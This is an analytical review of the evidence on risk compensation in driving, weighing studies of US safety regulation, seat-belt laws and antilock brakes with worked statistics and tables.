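The dispute about variables is hard to resolve because the answer depends so heavily on the projection. American deaths per mile had been falling for decades. In *What if Everything We Know About Highway Safety is Wrong?*, Semmens and Kresich (1987) report a drop from 18 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1925 to about 3 in 1985, or 3% a year. Semmens and Kresich, who are sceptical of safety regulation, note that the line is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale, with no obvious bend when the rules were introduced.

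Take a simplified version of Peltzman's problem. The death rate is 100 in 1965 and falls by exactly 3% a year, reaching 80.8 in 1972. Engineers expected the rules to cut deaths by 16.7%. How much of that benefit disappeared depends on how fast the rate would have fallen without the rules:

| Assumed yearly fall without the rules | Projected rate in 1972 | Apparent effect of the rules | Implied offset |
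|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 75.1 | Deaths up 7.5% | 145% |
| 3% | 80.8 | None | 100% |
| 2% | 86.8 | Deaths down 6.9% | 58% |
| 1% | 93.2 | Deaths down 13.3% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 96.6 | Deaths down 16.3% | 2% |

The actual deaths are the same in every row. An error of one percentage point a year in the assumed trend changes the estimated offset by about 40 percentage points, and an error of 2.5 points a year can make a rule that worked almost exactly as promised appear to have achieved nothing.

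One reason to expect the old trend to slow in the late 1960s was that the large generation born after the war was reaching driving age, and young men crash more than other drivers. If the rate would have fallen by only 1% a year without the rules, an unbroken 3% decline is evidence that the rules worked. Semmens and Kresich concede that the steady decline proves neither side right.

Looking for a sudden drop in deaths doesn't help either, because the rules applied only to new cars and the equipment spread as people replaced their old ones. If the whole 16.7% reduction came evenly over seven years, deaths would fall by a further 2.6% a year. On a chart covering six decades, that would look like a steeper decline during those years.

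### Re-estimating the effect with other equations

Graham and Garber (1984), in *Evaluating the effects of automobile safety regulation*, showed that Peltzman's results changed considerably when they made reasonable changes to his equation. Their own analysis of death rates suggested that the standards had saved tens of thousands of lives during the 1970s.

Sensitivity alone doesn't prove Peltzman wrong, since it makes any single equation less believable, including his critics'. But most later estimates count against him because they found a smaller offset than he did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting behaviour in the yearly figures, but the engineering effects seemed to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data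 and found little or no offset.

Keeler is the main exception. He used data from 2,627 American counties in 1970 and 1980, which gave him far more observations than Peltzman had and let him control for county features that his other variables missed. None of his estimates of the effect of safety-device regulation was statistically significant, which he took as some support for the offset hypothesis.

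That reading is too generous to the hypothesis. An estimate can be insignificant because the true effect is zero or because the study can't measure it precisely, and a test of the offset needs to rule out the 17% reduction that engineers predicted. By 1980 few cars from before the federal rules were still on the road, so counties would have differed little in how much of the safety equipment their cars had, and the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

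### Comparing regulated and unregulated cars

Robertson's second study, *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States* (1981), relied less on a projection. It used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes from 1975 to 1978 to compare vehicles built under different rules, adjusting for their type and age. Cars built to the federal standards had substantially fewer occupant deaths per 100 million miles and were involved in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Robertson estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths over the four years.

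About 188,000 people died on American roads in that period, so 37,000 fewer deaths is a reduction of roughly 16%, very close to the engineering estimate in Peltzman's abstract. But a fair estimate for the late 1970s would be higher because more cars had the equipment by then, so a partial offset is still possible.

The pedestrian result is harder for Peltzman to explain. If drivers of safer cars had offset their added protection by taking more risks, those cars should have hit more pedestrians, but they hit fewer. Better brakes may have helped, so drivers could still have taken slightly more risks, but they probably didn't endanger enough other people to cancel the whole benefit of the regulations.

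Maheshri and Winston object that studies of crashed cars ignore drivers who avoided a crash, but this applies only partly to Robertson's study. He calculated deaths per mile, so extra crashes caused by careless driving would raise his figures for the regulated cars. His weak point is the age of the cars. During the study, a 1967 car was 8 to 11 years old and a 1968 car, the first model year under the full federal standards, was 7 to 10, while earlier unregulated cars were older still. He could compare cars of the same age from before and after the change only within a narrow range of ages. Outside that range, he had to assume how much age itself adds to the risk. Old cars also tend to have different owners, who may drive them on different roads.

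### What national death rates can establish

In the 2016 interview, Peltzman called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it to redo it, but he still defends the question he was studying. His Chicago colleague Randall Kroszner writes in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* that Peltzman accepted criticism of how he used the data. Kroszner adds that seat belts turned out to save lives, though reckless driving and deaths outside the car offset part of the benefit.

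The method has an advantage over laboratory tests and records of individual crashes, because a national death rate includes pedestrians, drivers who never crash, and any other response a researcher might not think to measure. Official counts of lives saved leave some of this out. Kahane, working for the US road safety agency, combined records of fatal crashes with estimates of how well each device works to calculate the lives saved each year from 1960 to 2012. Such a calculation can't detect compensation, and may even count more lives saved when compensation causes more crashes. In the earlier example, a device cuts harm by 45% while crashes rise by 10%, so there are 110 potential deaths instead of 100. The calculation credits the device with saving 49.5 lives, although deaths have fallen by only 39.5.

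National figures have no comparison group, because the federal rules covered new cars everywhere in the country. Other countries can serve as one, but not a very good one. On his site Science Serving Society, Leonard Evans calculates that 15,217 fewer Americans would have died in 2002 if American deaths had fallen since 1979 by the same percentage as Britain's. Using Canada or Australia instead gives about 17,000 to 18,000. These figures are strong evidence that the other countries did better, but they don't identify which policy was responsible, because countries differ in many things besides their cars.

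The combined evidence makes a complete offset unlikely for the American equipment rules, but it can't distinguish an offset of 10% from one of 40%, and it provides very little information about what drivers did. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) points out that nearly all earlier studies had tested offsetting behaviour only indirectly, for instance through the gap between engineering and economic estimates. The same gap would appear if engineers had overestimated how well the devices worked.

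Anyone who wants to use a projection to judge a new measure can test the projection method first. They can fit the equation to data ending five years before the measure began, then check how well it predicts deaths over the next five years. If the prediction is wrong by 15% before the measure has begun, the same equation can't show whether a 17% benefit was offset.

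## Separating changed driving from who buckles up: seat-belt laws

Seat belts are easier to study than the federal equipment rules that Peltzman examined, because roadside observers can see who is wearing one and American states began to require them at different times. In a crash, a belt seems to cut the wearer's risk of death by roughly 40 to 60%. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, puts the figure at 45%, according to Virginia Tech's *If you think seatbelt use inconvenient, consider the inconvenience of being injured* (2013). Yet studies of laws that require belts find that deaths fall by less than 10%.

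Maheshri and Winston compared the two groups of results. Lave and Weber used crash tests and estimated a reduction of 40 to 50%. Evans compared pairs of people in the same crashed car, one belted and one not, and found a 42% reduction, while Eluru and Bhat used a statistical model of crash records and found 64%. Dee studied state belt laws and found a reduction of only 5 to 6%.

### Three causes that produce the same shortfall

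One possible cause is that crash records overstate how well belts protect people. After a crash, police may have to ask survivors whether they were belted, and people who could be fined have a reason to say yes. False answers add unbelted survivors to the belted group, which raises that group's recorded survival rate.

Another explanation is selective recruitment: if a law persuades careful drivers first, most of the new belt wearers are people who were unlikely to crash. The third is risk compensation, the only explanation of the three that involves a change in how people drive.

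Suppose a belt prevents 45% of deaths and a law raises belt use from 16% to 77%, as happened in the Canadian province of Newfoundland. If everyone is equally likely to crash, deaths should fall by about 30%. Now suppose that the 23% who still refuse to wear a belt crash twice as often as everyone else. Out of 100 drivers, count one unit of risk for each of the 77 who end up belted and two for each of the 23 who don't:

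- Before the law, 16 belted drivers contribute 16 × 0.55 = 8.8 units, the 61 who will later buckle up contribute 61, and the refusers contribute 46. The total is 115.8.
- After the law, 77 belted drivers contribute 77 × 0.55 = 42.4 units and the refusers still contribute 46. The total is 88.4.

Deaths fall by 24% although nobody has changed how they drive. An analyst who expected a 30% fall and attributed the shortfall to riskier driving would wrongly report that behaviour had offset 20% of the expected reduction.

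The other two causes could also produce a 24% fall in deaths. This would happen if everyone were equally likely to crash but belts prevented only 37% of deaths, or if belts were as effective as claimed but the newly belted drivers crashed 16% more often. We therefore can't distinguish the three causes from occupant deaths alone. Only compensation should increase deaths outside the car, by up to 10% in this example, and produce observable changes in driving.

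### How different are the people who refuse?

In *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (Science Serving Society, 1991), Evans collects seven estimates of how much more often unbelted drivers crash or break traffic laws than belted ones. Several come from Michigan before it had a belt law. Researchers photographed approaching cars, noted whether the driver was belted, and used the number plate to find the driver's record. Unbelted drivers had rates 28 to 86% higher, averaging 53%. The difference was smallest for crashes between two vehicles, probably because careful drivers still get hit by careless ones.

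*Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) describes observations on a freeway near Detroit, where drivers without belts tended to follow the car in front more closely than belted drivers did and were more likely to be within a second of it.

These figures compare different people, so they are not evidence against compensation. If belts make their wearers a little less careful, the 53% is what remains after that effect, and the underlying difference in caution would be even larger.

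Evans turns the 53% into a prediction. Imagine all drivers in a line from the most to the least willing to wear a belt, with crash risk rising along it. If a share *u* of drivers wear belts and each belt cuts the risk of death by *e*, the fall in deaths compared with nobody wearing one is

*e* × *u*(1 + *cu*²)/(1 + *c*),

where *c* is about 0.47. Without selective recruitment *c* would be zero and the fall would be simply *e* × *u*. The formula implies that the most reluctant driver crashes about 2.4 times as often as the most willing. That is an extrapolation, since the Michigan data only compared the 14% who wore belts with the 86% who did not.

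With *e* at 45%, the formula gives these reductions in deaths among the people a law covers:

| Change in belt use | Expected fall if all drivers crash equally often | Expected fall with Evans's selective recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 9.9% | 7.4% |
| 16% to 77% | 29.6% | 26.5% |
| 40% to 90% | 27.4% | 28.6% |

Selective recruitment matters most when a law raises belt use from low to moderate. In the last row, it slightly increases the benefit because the law is reaching the drivers who crash most. The same increase in belt use can therefore save more lives later on, even if the early results were disappointing.

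### Watching people drive with and without a belt

Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, compared driving in Newfoundland before and after its seat-belt law with driving in Nova Scotia, which had no law and no change in belt use. They looked at speed, following distance, stopping when the lights turned amber and turning left across oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundland drivers slowed down on four-lane expressways relative to those in Nova Scotia.

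This is strong evidence against a large response, since most of the drivers in Newfoundland had only just started wearing belts. If each of them had sped up by 3 km/h, the average speed would have risen by nearly 2 km/h. Lund and Zador conclude that risk compensation "seems to have no merit" as an explanation of what happens after such laws. That goes too far, because drivers could have responded in ways nobody measured, such as by paying less attention or making more trips at night.

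A Dutch study suggests the opposite. Deaths in the Netherlands had fallen less than expected after belts became compulsory, and Janssen (1994), in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour*, investigated why. He had people who did not normally wear a belt drive an instrumented car along 10 km of motorway twice, once with the belt on and once with it off. Emous (1990), in *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger*, reports that Janssen concluded that feeling safe made belted drivers go faster and drive less safely.

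Janssen was right to study people who would otherwise leave the belt off, because theirs is the behaviour a law changes. Maheshri and Winston object to instrumented-car studies in general, arguing that people drive differently when watched and that volunteers are not typical. Those objections matter less when the same person is watched driving both with and without a belt. A bigger problem is that a single trip with an unfamiliar belt is weak evidence of how someone will drive after a year of wearing one.

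A go-kart experiment suggests why the Canadian and Dutch results might differ. For *Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, a dissertation supervised by the psychologist Scott Geller, Streff (1986) had students drive a five-horsepower kart around an oval clay track about 100 metres long. Each student drove two sets of 15 laps. Streff randomly assigned them to wear a harness in both sets, in neither, only in the first or only in the second.

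Students who wore the harness from the start were no faster than those who started without it. But those who put it on for the second set sped up more than students who made no change or took it off. The groups that made no change control for any speed gained through practice. Streff suggests that a belt makes people feel safer only when they can compare it with being unbelted.

If he is right, a belt law might cause some compensation when people first buckle up, but the effect would fade as they forget what driving without a belt was like. The experiment did not follow anyone long enough to test this. A fenced track with no other traffic also gives people less reason for caution than a public road.

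Ordinary driving records can't replace such experiments, even if they follow the same person from trip to trip. In data Virginia Tech reported from 100 instrumented vehicles, occasional belt users were more likely to buckle up for trips on fast roads. Their belted trips would be faster than their unbelted ones even if the belt had no effect on how they drove.

### Comparing American states as their laws changed

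New York introduced the first American belt law in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire had followed by the end of 1995. Some states passed primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for being unbelted. Others passed secondary laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else. Because states passed their laws at different times, researchers could compare states that had just passed one with states that had not. Peltzman could not make that comparison because he studied a national rule.

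*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. It estimated separately how much a law raises belt use and how much belt use reduces deaths, two questions that most earlier studies had combined. Secondary laws raised use by about 11 percentage points and primary laws by about 22.

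The effect of belt use on deaths is hard to measure because danger can itself make people buckle up. When Cohen and Einav compared states with one another, 10% higher belt use went with about 1% more occupant deaths. When they compared each state with itself over time, 10% higher use went with about 0.5% fewer deaths. The reduction grew to 1.3% when they used only the changes in belt use that the laws had caused. That last estimate assumes that states did not pass the laws in response to rising deaths. Cohen and Einav looked for such a pattern and found none, and an official survey attributed the timing of the laws mostly to politics.

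In the simple comparison, states with more belt use also had more deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, as the Peltzman effect predicts. That relationship disappeared when Cohen and Einav applied the same correction, relying on the changes in belt use caused by laws. They suspect that some earlier studies found compensation because those studies did not account for people buckling up where driving was dangerous.

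In one version of the analysis, primary laws were associated with about 8% more deaths among people outside cars, which did not fit the other results. Cohen and Einav note that the association disappears in another version and conclude that something unexplained is responsible.

Anderson, Liang and Sabia repeated this work in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022; journal version 2024) and extended it to 2019, adding years in which 21 states upgraded from secondary to primary laws. The usual method can compare states that are just adopting a law with states that already have one, which distorts the estimate if a law's effect grows over time. They therefore ran the analysis again using only states that never adopted that type of law as the comparison.

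Primary laws were associated with 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths under both methods. Secondary laws had a smaller effect that depended on the method, with a reduction of about 4% in one version and close to zero in another. Occupant deaths showed no unusual trend before a primary law took effect. They were about 5% lower in the year it took effect and nearly 9% lower after four or more years. This reduction grew over time, whereas risk homeostasis predicts that it would fade.

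Most of the estimates for people outside cars were close to zero. But when Anderson and colleagues gave more weight to states with larger populations, upgrading to a primary law was associated with about 14% more deaths outside cars in the years to 1997, which they describe as consistent with compensation. According to Cohen and Einav, upgrading raised belt use by only about 13 percentage points, so to account for those deaths, the newly belted drivers would have had to double the rate at which they killed people outside their cars. That is very hard to believe when observers in Newfoundland saw almost no change in driving. The 8% rise in the earlier study would require an increase of nearly 40% among the newly belted, which also seems too large.

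The studies can't rule out a modest response, however. If a primary law gets another 22% of drivers to wear belts and those drivers crash 10% more often, deaths outside cars should rise by about 2%. None of the estimates is precise enough to detect such a small rise reliably. One of the main estimates for primary laws, covering all the years to 2019, is compatible with a change in these deaths from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 13%. So these studies are strong evidence against a complete offset, but they would easily miss an offset of 10 or 15%.

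### Adams and the British law

Belt use rose much more in Britain than in most American states. It went from 40% to more than 90% when belts became compulsory in front seats on 31 January 1983. John Adams had argued against the law before it took effect. He compared road deaths in 18 countries and found no convincing evidence that belt laws had reduced them. He thought that belted drivers took more risks and that some injuries shifted from people in cars to people outside them.

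Evans replies in the Science Serving Society chapter that most belt laws were too weak to produce a visible fall in deaths. A typical law raised use from about 20% to 40%. He estimates a belt's protection at 41% and expects this rise in use to cut deaths among the people covered by 6.7%, or about 3% of all road deaths. A change that small is easy to miss, because American road deaths are about 50% higher in July and August than in January and February. He compares belts to a new heart operation, whose effect nobody would expect to see in national heart disease deaths. Adams's comparison of countries was therefore weak evidence for compensation, because he would probably have found much the same thing if nobody had changed their driving.

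That defence does not work for Britain, where the formula predicts a fall of more than a quarter in deaths among front-seat occupants. Deaths did fall after the law. Adams then argued that belts might not have caused the fall, because new breath tests for drink-driving had started at about the same time.

Breath tests are a reasonable alternative explanation, but they should protect pedestrians and cyclists as well as people in cars. Cohen and Einav cite a study of British casualties by Harvey and Durbin that found a significant rise in deaths among people outside cars. That rise fits Adams's claim about riskier driving much better than his point about breath tests, and it is probably the best evidence for his side.

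Still, this evidence comes from one country that changed its law on one date, so anything else that affected walking or cycling in 1983 would appear in the figures as an effect of belts. Cohen and Einav make this objection to single-law studies in general, and those studies disagree. In New Jersey, Asch and colleagues found fewer deaths per accident after the belt law but significantly more accidents, whereas Cohen and Einav found no significant change in the number of accidents across 17 states.

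### Can crash records reveal an offset?

Maheshri and Winston argue that most road safety research can't detect compensation even in principle. A person's risk of dying on the road is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in the crash, and police reports provide almost no information about the chance of crashing. An estimate from these reports gives the true effect of a belt only if belted and unbelted people crash equally often. Risk compensation would make belted people crash more often, while selective recruitment would mean that unbelted people crash more often because riskier drivers are less likely to buckle up.

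They are right, and more elaborate statistics don't easily solve the problem. A researcher would need something that affects whether people crash but not how severe the crash is, and it is hard to think of anything on a road that does. Evans compared pairs of people in the same car. Because both experience the same speed and impact, this is a good way to isolate what the belt did in the crash, but it can't show whether the driver would have crashed without a belt.

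Maheshri and Winston go further and say that relying on such studies for policy would "mistake the physics of the collision for the economics of the accident". But nobody can calculate an offset without first knowing how well the belt works in a crash, and crash records supply that number, which is one of the two a regulator needs.

Their main evidence that the bias is large is the contrast between 40 to 60% in the crash studies and about 10% or less in the law studies, but most of that contrast disappears when the quantities are made comparable. They acknowledge that the studies "estimate different estimands", meaning different quantities, but say that differences in context can't explain the contrast. The crash studies estimate the effect of one person going from unbelted to belted, while the law studies estimate the effect on a whole state when a law persuades another 11 or 22% of its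 people to buckle up.

Average belt use without a law was about 30% in Cohen and Einav's data. Starting from there, belts that prevent 45% of deaths should produce these results:

| | Secondary law | Primary law |
|---|---|---|
| Change in belt use | 30% to 41% | 30% to 52% |
| Expected fall if all drivers crash equally often | 6% | 11% |
| Expected fall with Evans's selective recruitment | 4% | 9% |
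| Fall estimated by Anderson and colleagues | 1 to 4% | 5 to 9% |

The estimates are at or somewhat below what a belt with 45% protection should achieve if drivers did not compensate. Factors other than compensation could make them a little low. Observers count belt use in daylight and in front seats, but the risk of a fatal crash is highest at night, when the people on the road may be less willing to buckle up. Many state laws also did not cover passengers in the back. Both factors would mean that belt use rose less among the people most likely to die than the roadside counts suggest.

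Changed driving could account for some of the remaining gap, but the estimates are too imprecise to show how much, if any. The highest estimate for primary laws, 9%, has a margin of error from about 3 to 15%, so the true effect could be half the effect predicted in the table or well above it. Showing compensation would require finding extra crashes or extra deaths outside cars, and the evidence for those is mostly negative.

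Maheshri and Winston also point to the years from 2000 to 2023, when American belt use rose from about 70% to 92% but road deaths fell by only 2%. If belts cut the risk of death in a crash by 45% and everyone was equally likely to crash, deaths among car occupants should have fallen by about 14%. Maheshri and Winston say it is difficult to identify other changes that could have hidden the benefit of belts, but traffic growth is an obvious one. The 2% appears to refer to the number of deaths, and Americans drove nearly a fifth more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by something like 17%. That is close to the predicted 14%, but it isn't good evidence that belts had their full effect, because cars, phones and the number of pedestrian deaths also changed during those years.

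The distinction matters for their view that states passed belt laws too early. They argue that lawmakers who expected the risk of death to fall by 40 to 60% got far less, while many people found belts a nuisance. Lawmakers who expected total deaths to fall that much were certainly wrong. But people who buckled up because of the laws probably did get most of that protection, so the case against the laws has to depend mainly on how much those people disliked wearing belts. In 1995, when 49 states had some kind of belt law, about a third of American motorists still did not wear one.

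## Using random assignment and crash types: antilock brakes

Drivers mostly decide for themselves whether to wear a seat belt, so anyone comparing belted with unbelted drivers has to work out how the two groups already differed. Researchers could avoid this problem with antilock brakes because, in the early 1980s, some Munich taxis had them and drivers were assigned to taxis at random. Antilock brakes also affect some kinds of crash much more than others, so researchers could look for changes in driving in the mix of crash types as well as in the total number of crashes.

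Drivers can feel antilock brakes working and can use them to save time, so risk compensation is likely by Hedlund's four conditions.

### What the brakes do, and what engineers expected

A driver who brakes too hard locks the wheels, which then slide instead of rolling. If the front wheels lock, the car keeps going straight however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it can spin. An antilock brake system (ABS) detects that a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies the brake on that wheel many times a second. The driver only has to keep pressing the pedal.

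Antilock brakes (ABS) work very well on a test track. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) describes tests that NHTSA ran in Ohio between 1988 and 1991 on 14 vehicles, with ABS on and then off. No vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line panic stops with ABS on. With it off, vehicles swung round in 72 of 88 stops on a wet, slippery road sealant. ABS typically shortened stops by 5% on dry concrete and 14% on wet asphalt or concrete. It lengthened them by 28% on gravel, where locked wheels push up a ridge that helps stop the car.

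The test drivers were experts who knew to brake firmly and steer gently, but an ordinary driver in a panic may do neither.

The best-known forecast came from Germany. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* reports that Langwieder examined crash records for cars without ABS and predicted in 1986 that fitting it to every car could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15%. This method is inherently biased in favor of ABS, because such records include crashes that ABS might have prevented but not crashes that happen only because a car has it.

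### The Munich taxis

Biehl, Aschenbrenner and Wurm tested whether drivers would cancel the whole benefit of ABS, as risk homeostasis predicts. They randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS and collected data on their accidents from 1981 to 1983. In 1985 and 1986 they gathered data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes.

German insurers found that cars with ABS tended to crash more often than similar cars without it, possibly because riskier drivers chose to buy it. Random assignment removed this possibility in Munich, where drivers did not choose whether their cars had ABS.

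The taxis with ABS had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, and the total was about the same. Their drivers seemed to have reduced their caution on snow and ice by more than the brakes justified. The extra crashes were milder than the ones ABS prevented, so Evans concludes that the brakes did reduce harm, though by less than expected. That conclusion depends on sorting a fairly small number of crashes by type and severity, so it is much less certain than the result for the total.

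The later observations are more direct evidence that driving changed. According to Wilde's book *Target Risk*, observers rode in the taxis as ordinary passengers. They found that drivers with ABS cornered more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and got into more situations where someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision.

The researchers identified six ways drivers might be compensating. One was paying less attention because they felt safer, and another was overestimating how safe ABS made them in certain conditions. Overestimation is more worrying because drivers who expect ABS to stop them quickly on ice can end up in more danger than before. Those who understand their brakes may give up some safety to save time and still be better off overall.

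### How large an effect Munich could have missed

Wilde reports 747 accidents over three years, with a slightly higher rate among the ABS taxis that could easily have been chance. If the two groups were the same size and had about 373 accidents each, the 95% confidence interval would run from a 13% fall in accidents to a 15% rise. The higher rate among the ABS taxis moves that range up a little, but a modest benefit is still possible.

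The number of crashes a study needs rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. This table assumes two groups of equal size and the usual 5% significance test:

| True fall in crashes | Crashes needed in the group without ABS for an 80% chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 350 |
| 15% | About 650 |
| 10% | About 1,500 |
| 6% | About 4,200 |
| 2% | About 39,000 |

The Munich study could therefore reliably detect a fall of about 20%, but not one of 10 or 15%. The forecast also concerned severe crashes, and only some of the 747 crashes can have been severe. These calculations slightly overstate the study's ability to detect a fall, because they treat every crash as independent, when a few accident-prone drivers can each have several.

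The study is good evidence that ABS did not make these taxis dramatically safer, and reasonable evidence that drivers adapted to it. It was too small to show that drivers cancelled the whole benefit, though it is often cited for that claim.

### Taxis on the road to Oslo airport

Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) studied driving behaviour instead of crashes in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*. They filmed traffic heading for Oslo airport and measured the speed, following distance and lane position of 213 taxis. When the taxis arrived, the drivers filled in a questionnaire about themselves, their driving and whether the car had ABS or an airbag. The researchers expected drivers to compensate more for ABS, which can prevent a crash, than for an airbag, which only reduces injuries.

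Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle in front at shorter time intervals than taxis without it, as the researchers had predicted. The drivers did not know they were being measured, so they had no reason to change how they drove. ABS was not related to speed, but traffic was dense and drivers may not have been able to go as fast as they liked.

However, nobody assigned these taxis at random. Drivers with ABS also wore seat belts less and changed lanes less often. Sagberg and colleagues found that these differences might come from the drivers' backgrounds or from other features of the cars. The difference in following distance remained after the same adjustments, but adjustments can only account for what a questionnaire asks about. The Munich study had a better design than the Oslo study but weaker measurement. Their results point the same way, so some compensation is quite likely.

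### Comparing wet roads with dry ones

Evans, who worked for General Motors, took advantage of the company's decision to make ABS standard on seven models in 1992, none of which had offered it in 1991. Buyers of a given model could not choose, which removes much of the selection problem. ABS should help most on wet roads, so in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (1998) he asked whether it reduced the number of wet-road crashes relative to dry-road ones. The police-reported crashes in Texas for 1992 and 1993 were:

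| | Wet road | Dry road | Wet divided by dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, 1992, with ABS | 579 | 3,118 | 0.186 |
| Seven models, 1991, without ABS | 1,219 | 4,865 | 0.251 |
| Other 1992 vehicles | 16,509 | 72,361 | 0.228 |
| Other 1991 vehicles | 21,715 | 85,810 | 0.253 |

The ratio with ABS is 0.741 times the ratio without it, which looks like a 26% fall in wet-road risk. But the ABS cars were also a year newer, and crash patterns change as cars age. Also, nearly all the 1991 cars were already on the road in January 1992, while dealers sold the 1992 models gradually through the year. If that January was unusually wet, the older cars would have had wet-road crashes when few of the 1992 models were on the road.

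The other vehicles in the table help correct for both problems because their brakes did not change in the same way. Their ratio was 0.902 times as high for 1992 models as for 1991 models. Dividing 0.741 by 0.902 gives 0.822, so ABS cut wet-road risk relative to dry-road risk by about 18%, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Nearly a third of the apparent 26% reduction was not due to ABS.

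Adding Missouri, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Indiana reduced the estimate to 10%, with a standard error of 3. ABS cars also had a 22% lower relative risk of hitting pedestrians, though this result just missed statistical significance. Their relative risk of rolling over was 39% higher.

For rear-end crashes, Evans used side impacts to estimate how much the cars were on the road. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead and 30% more likely to be hit from behind. On dry roads, ABS had no clear effect on either risk.

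Shorter stopping distances could explain the rise in cars struck from behind without any change in drivers' attitudes to risk. A car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the driver behind, who may not have ABS. The Peltzman effect also predicts harm to other road users, but harm from compensation should persist as more cars get ABS, whereas some of the harm from shorter stops should disappear.

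#### What the ratio can't show

If ABS made people drive less carefully on every road, wet and dry crashes could rise together without changing their ratio. Evans assumes that ABS had no effect on dry roads. About a fifth of crashes happen on wet roads, so under that assumption the 10% fall there means about 2% fewer crashes in total. According to the table above, a Munich-style experiment would need about 39,000 crashes in each group to detect that drop.

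Evans also suggests that slightly faster driving might raise dry-road risk by "a percent or so". With the measured wet-to-dry ratio held fixed, a 1% rise on dry roads would reduce the overall benefit from 2.1% to about 1.1%. A change in driving too small to see would therefore remove about half the benefit.

### American crashes from 1989 to 2007

NHTSA's analysts compared crashes that ABS might affect with crashes that it should hardly affect, such as being hit while stopped. This comparison can reveal compensation that Evans's ratio would hide, because a driver who speeds everywhere will hit more things but should not be hit much more often while stopped.

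The agency's 1994 analysis of fatal crashes found an unexpected rise in crashes in which a car rolled over or hit a fixed object, such as a tree, relative to collisions between vehicles on dry roads. In the last two model years of cars without ABS, there were 431 of these rollover and fixed-object crashes and 1,021 involvements in dry-road collisions. In the first two model years with ABS, the figures were 463 and 858, so the ratio rose by 28%, from 0.422 to 0.540. Fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, animals and trains fell by 27%, and those with other vehicles on wet roads fell by 24%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

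Three studies published between 2000 and 2002 no longer found a significant increase in cars running off the road, and safety researchers came to think the problem had faded. Kahane and Dang point out that the increase had merely stopped being statistically significant, partly because these studies used only two or three years of crash data. Many models had also gained airbags at about the same time as ABS. Airbags prevent some deaths in frontal crashes, so a study that ignored them could credit ABS with lives that airbags had saved.

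Their own analysis corrected for airbags and covered crashes from 1995 to 2007. It gave these changes for cars with ABS:

| | Fatal crashes | All police-reported crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All types | −1% | −6% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +1% |
| Running off a wet, snowy or icy road | +34% | +13% |
| Hitting a fixed object side-on | +30% | +20% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | +8% |
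| At fault in a collision with another vehicle | −4% | −17% |
| The same, on a wet, snowy or icy road | −12% | −37% |

The 90% margin of error for all fatal crashes runs from a 4% fall to a 2% rise, so the estimate is precise and close to zero. The 6% fall in all crashes and the 9% rise in fatal run-off-road crashes are both clearly real. Light trucks and vans similarly had 8% fewer crashes overall and almost no change in fatal ones.

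ABS can be worth its cost even if it saves no lives. Kahane and Dang estimate that it costs about $382 a vehicle, or $6.5 billion a year for all new American vehicles. Preventing 7% of property damage and minor injuries would save $6.0 to $7.6 billion.

### Why more cars left the road

The American result could have fallen short of the German forecast for several reasons other than drivers offsetting nearly all of the benefit.

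#### Misusing the pedal

Drivers of older cars had learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road, which interferes with ABS. Others may have taken their foot off the brake when the pedal began to vibrate and make noise. From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers told drivers to keep pressing the pedal, and the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes shrank from 28% to 9%.

A study by Harless and Hoffer fits this account. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with ABS had 64% more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers had 11% fewer. The increase had disappeared by 1996 to 1998. Harless and Hoffer suggest that drinking drivers took longer to learn how the brakes worked. These drivers may also have taken more risks because they had ABS, but it is hard to see why they would have stopped within about three years.

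Misuse probably explains some of the early increase, but it doesn't easily explain the rest. Drivers who let go of the pedal should also hit more cars and pedestrians, but those collisions fell even in the early data. In the later data, newer cars showed about the same increase as older ones, although their drivers had had more time to learn. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among women and older men driving cars with ABS, even when they were knowledgeable about it. It suggests physical strength may be part of the reason.

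#### Steering that still works in a panic

A frightened driver may brake as hard as possible and steer sharply to one side. Without ABS, the front wheels lock, steering has no effect and the car slides into whatever is ahead. ABS lets the car turn, so it misses the obstacle but may leave the road. This isn't risk compensation, because the driver has taken no extra risk.

This explanation fits the mix of crashes better than any other. It predicts fewer collisions with vehicles and pedestrians ahead and more cars running off the road. It also fits the large rise in side-on impacts with trees and poles, since a car usually has to be sliding sideways to hit one side-on. Kahane and Dang add that hard braking on a wet road uses much of the tyres' grip, so even moderate steering can start a slide. Fatal side-on impacts rose by 85% on wet, snowy or icy roads.

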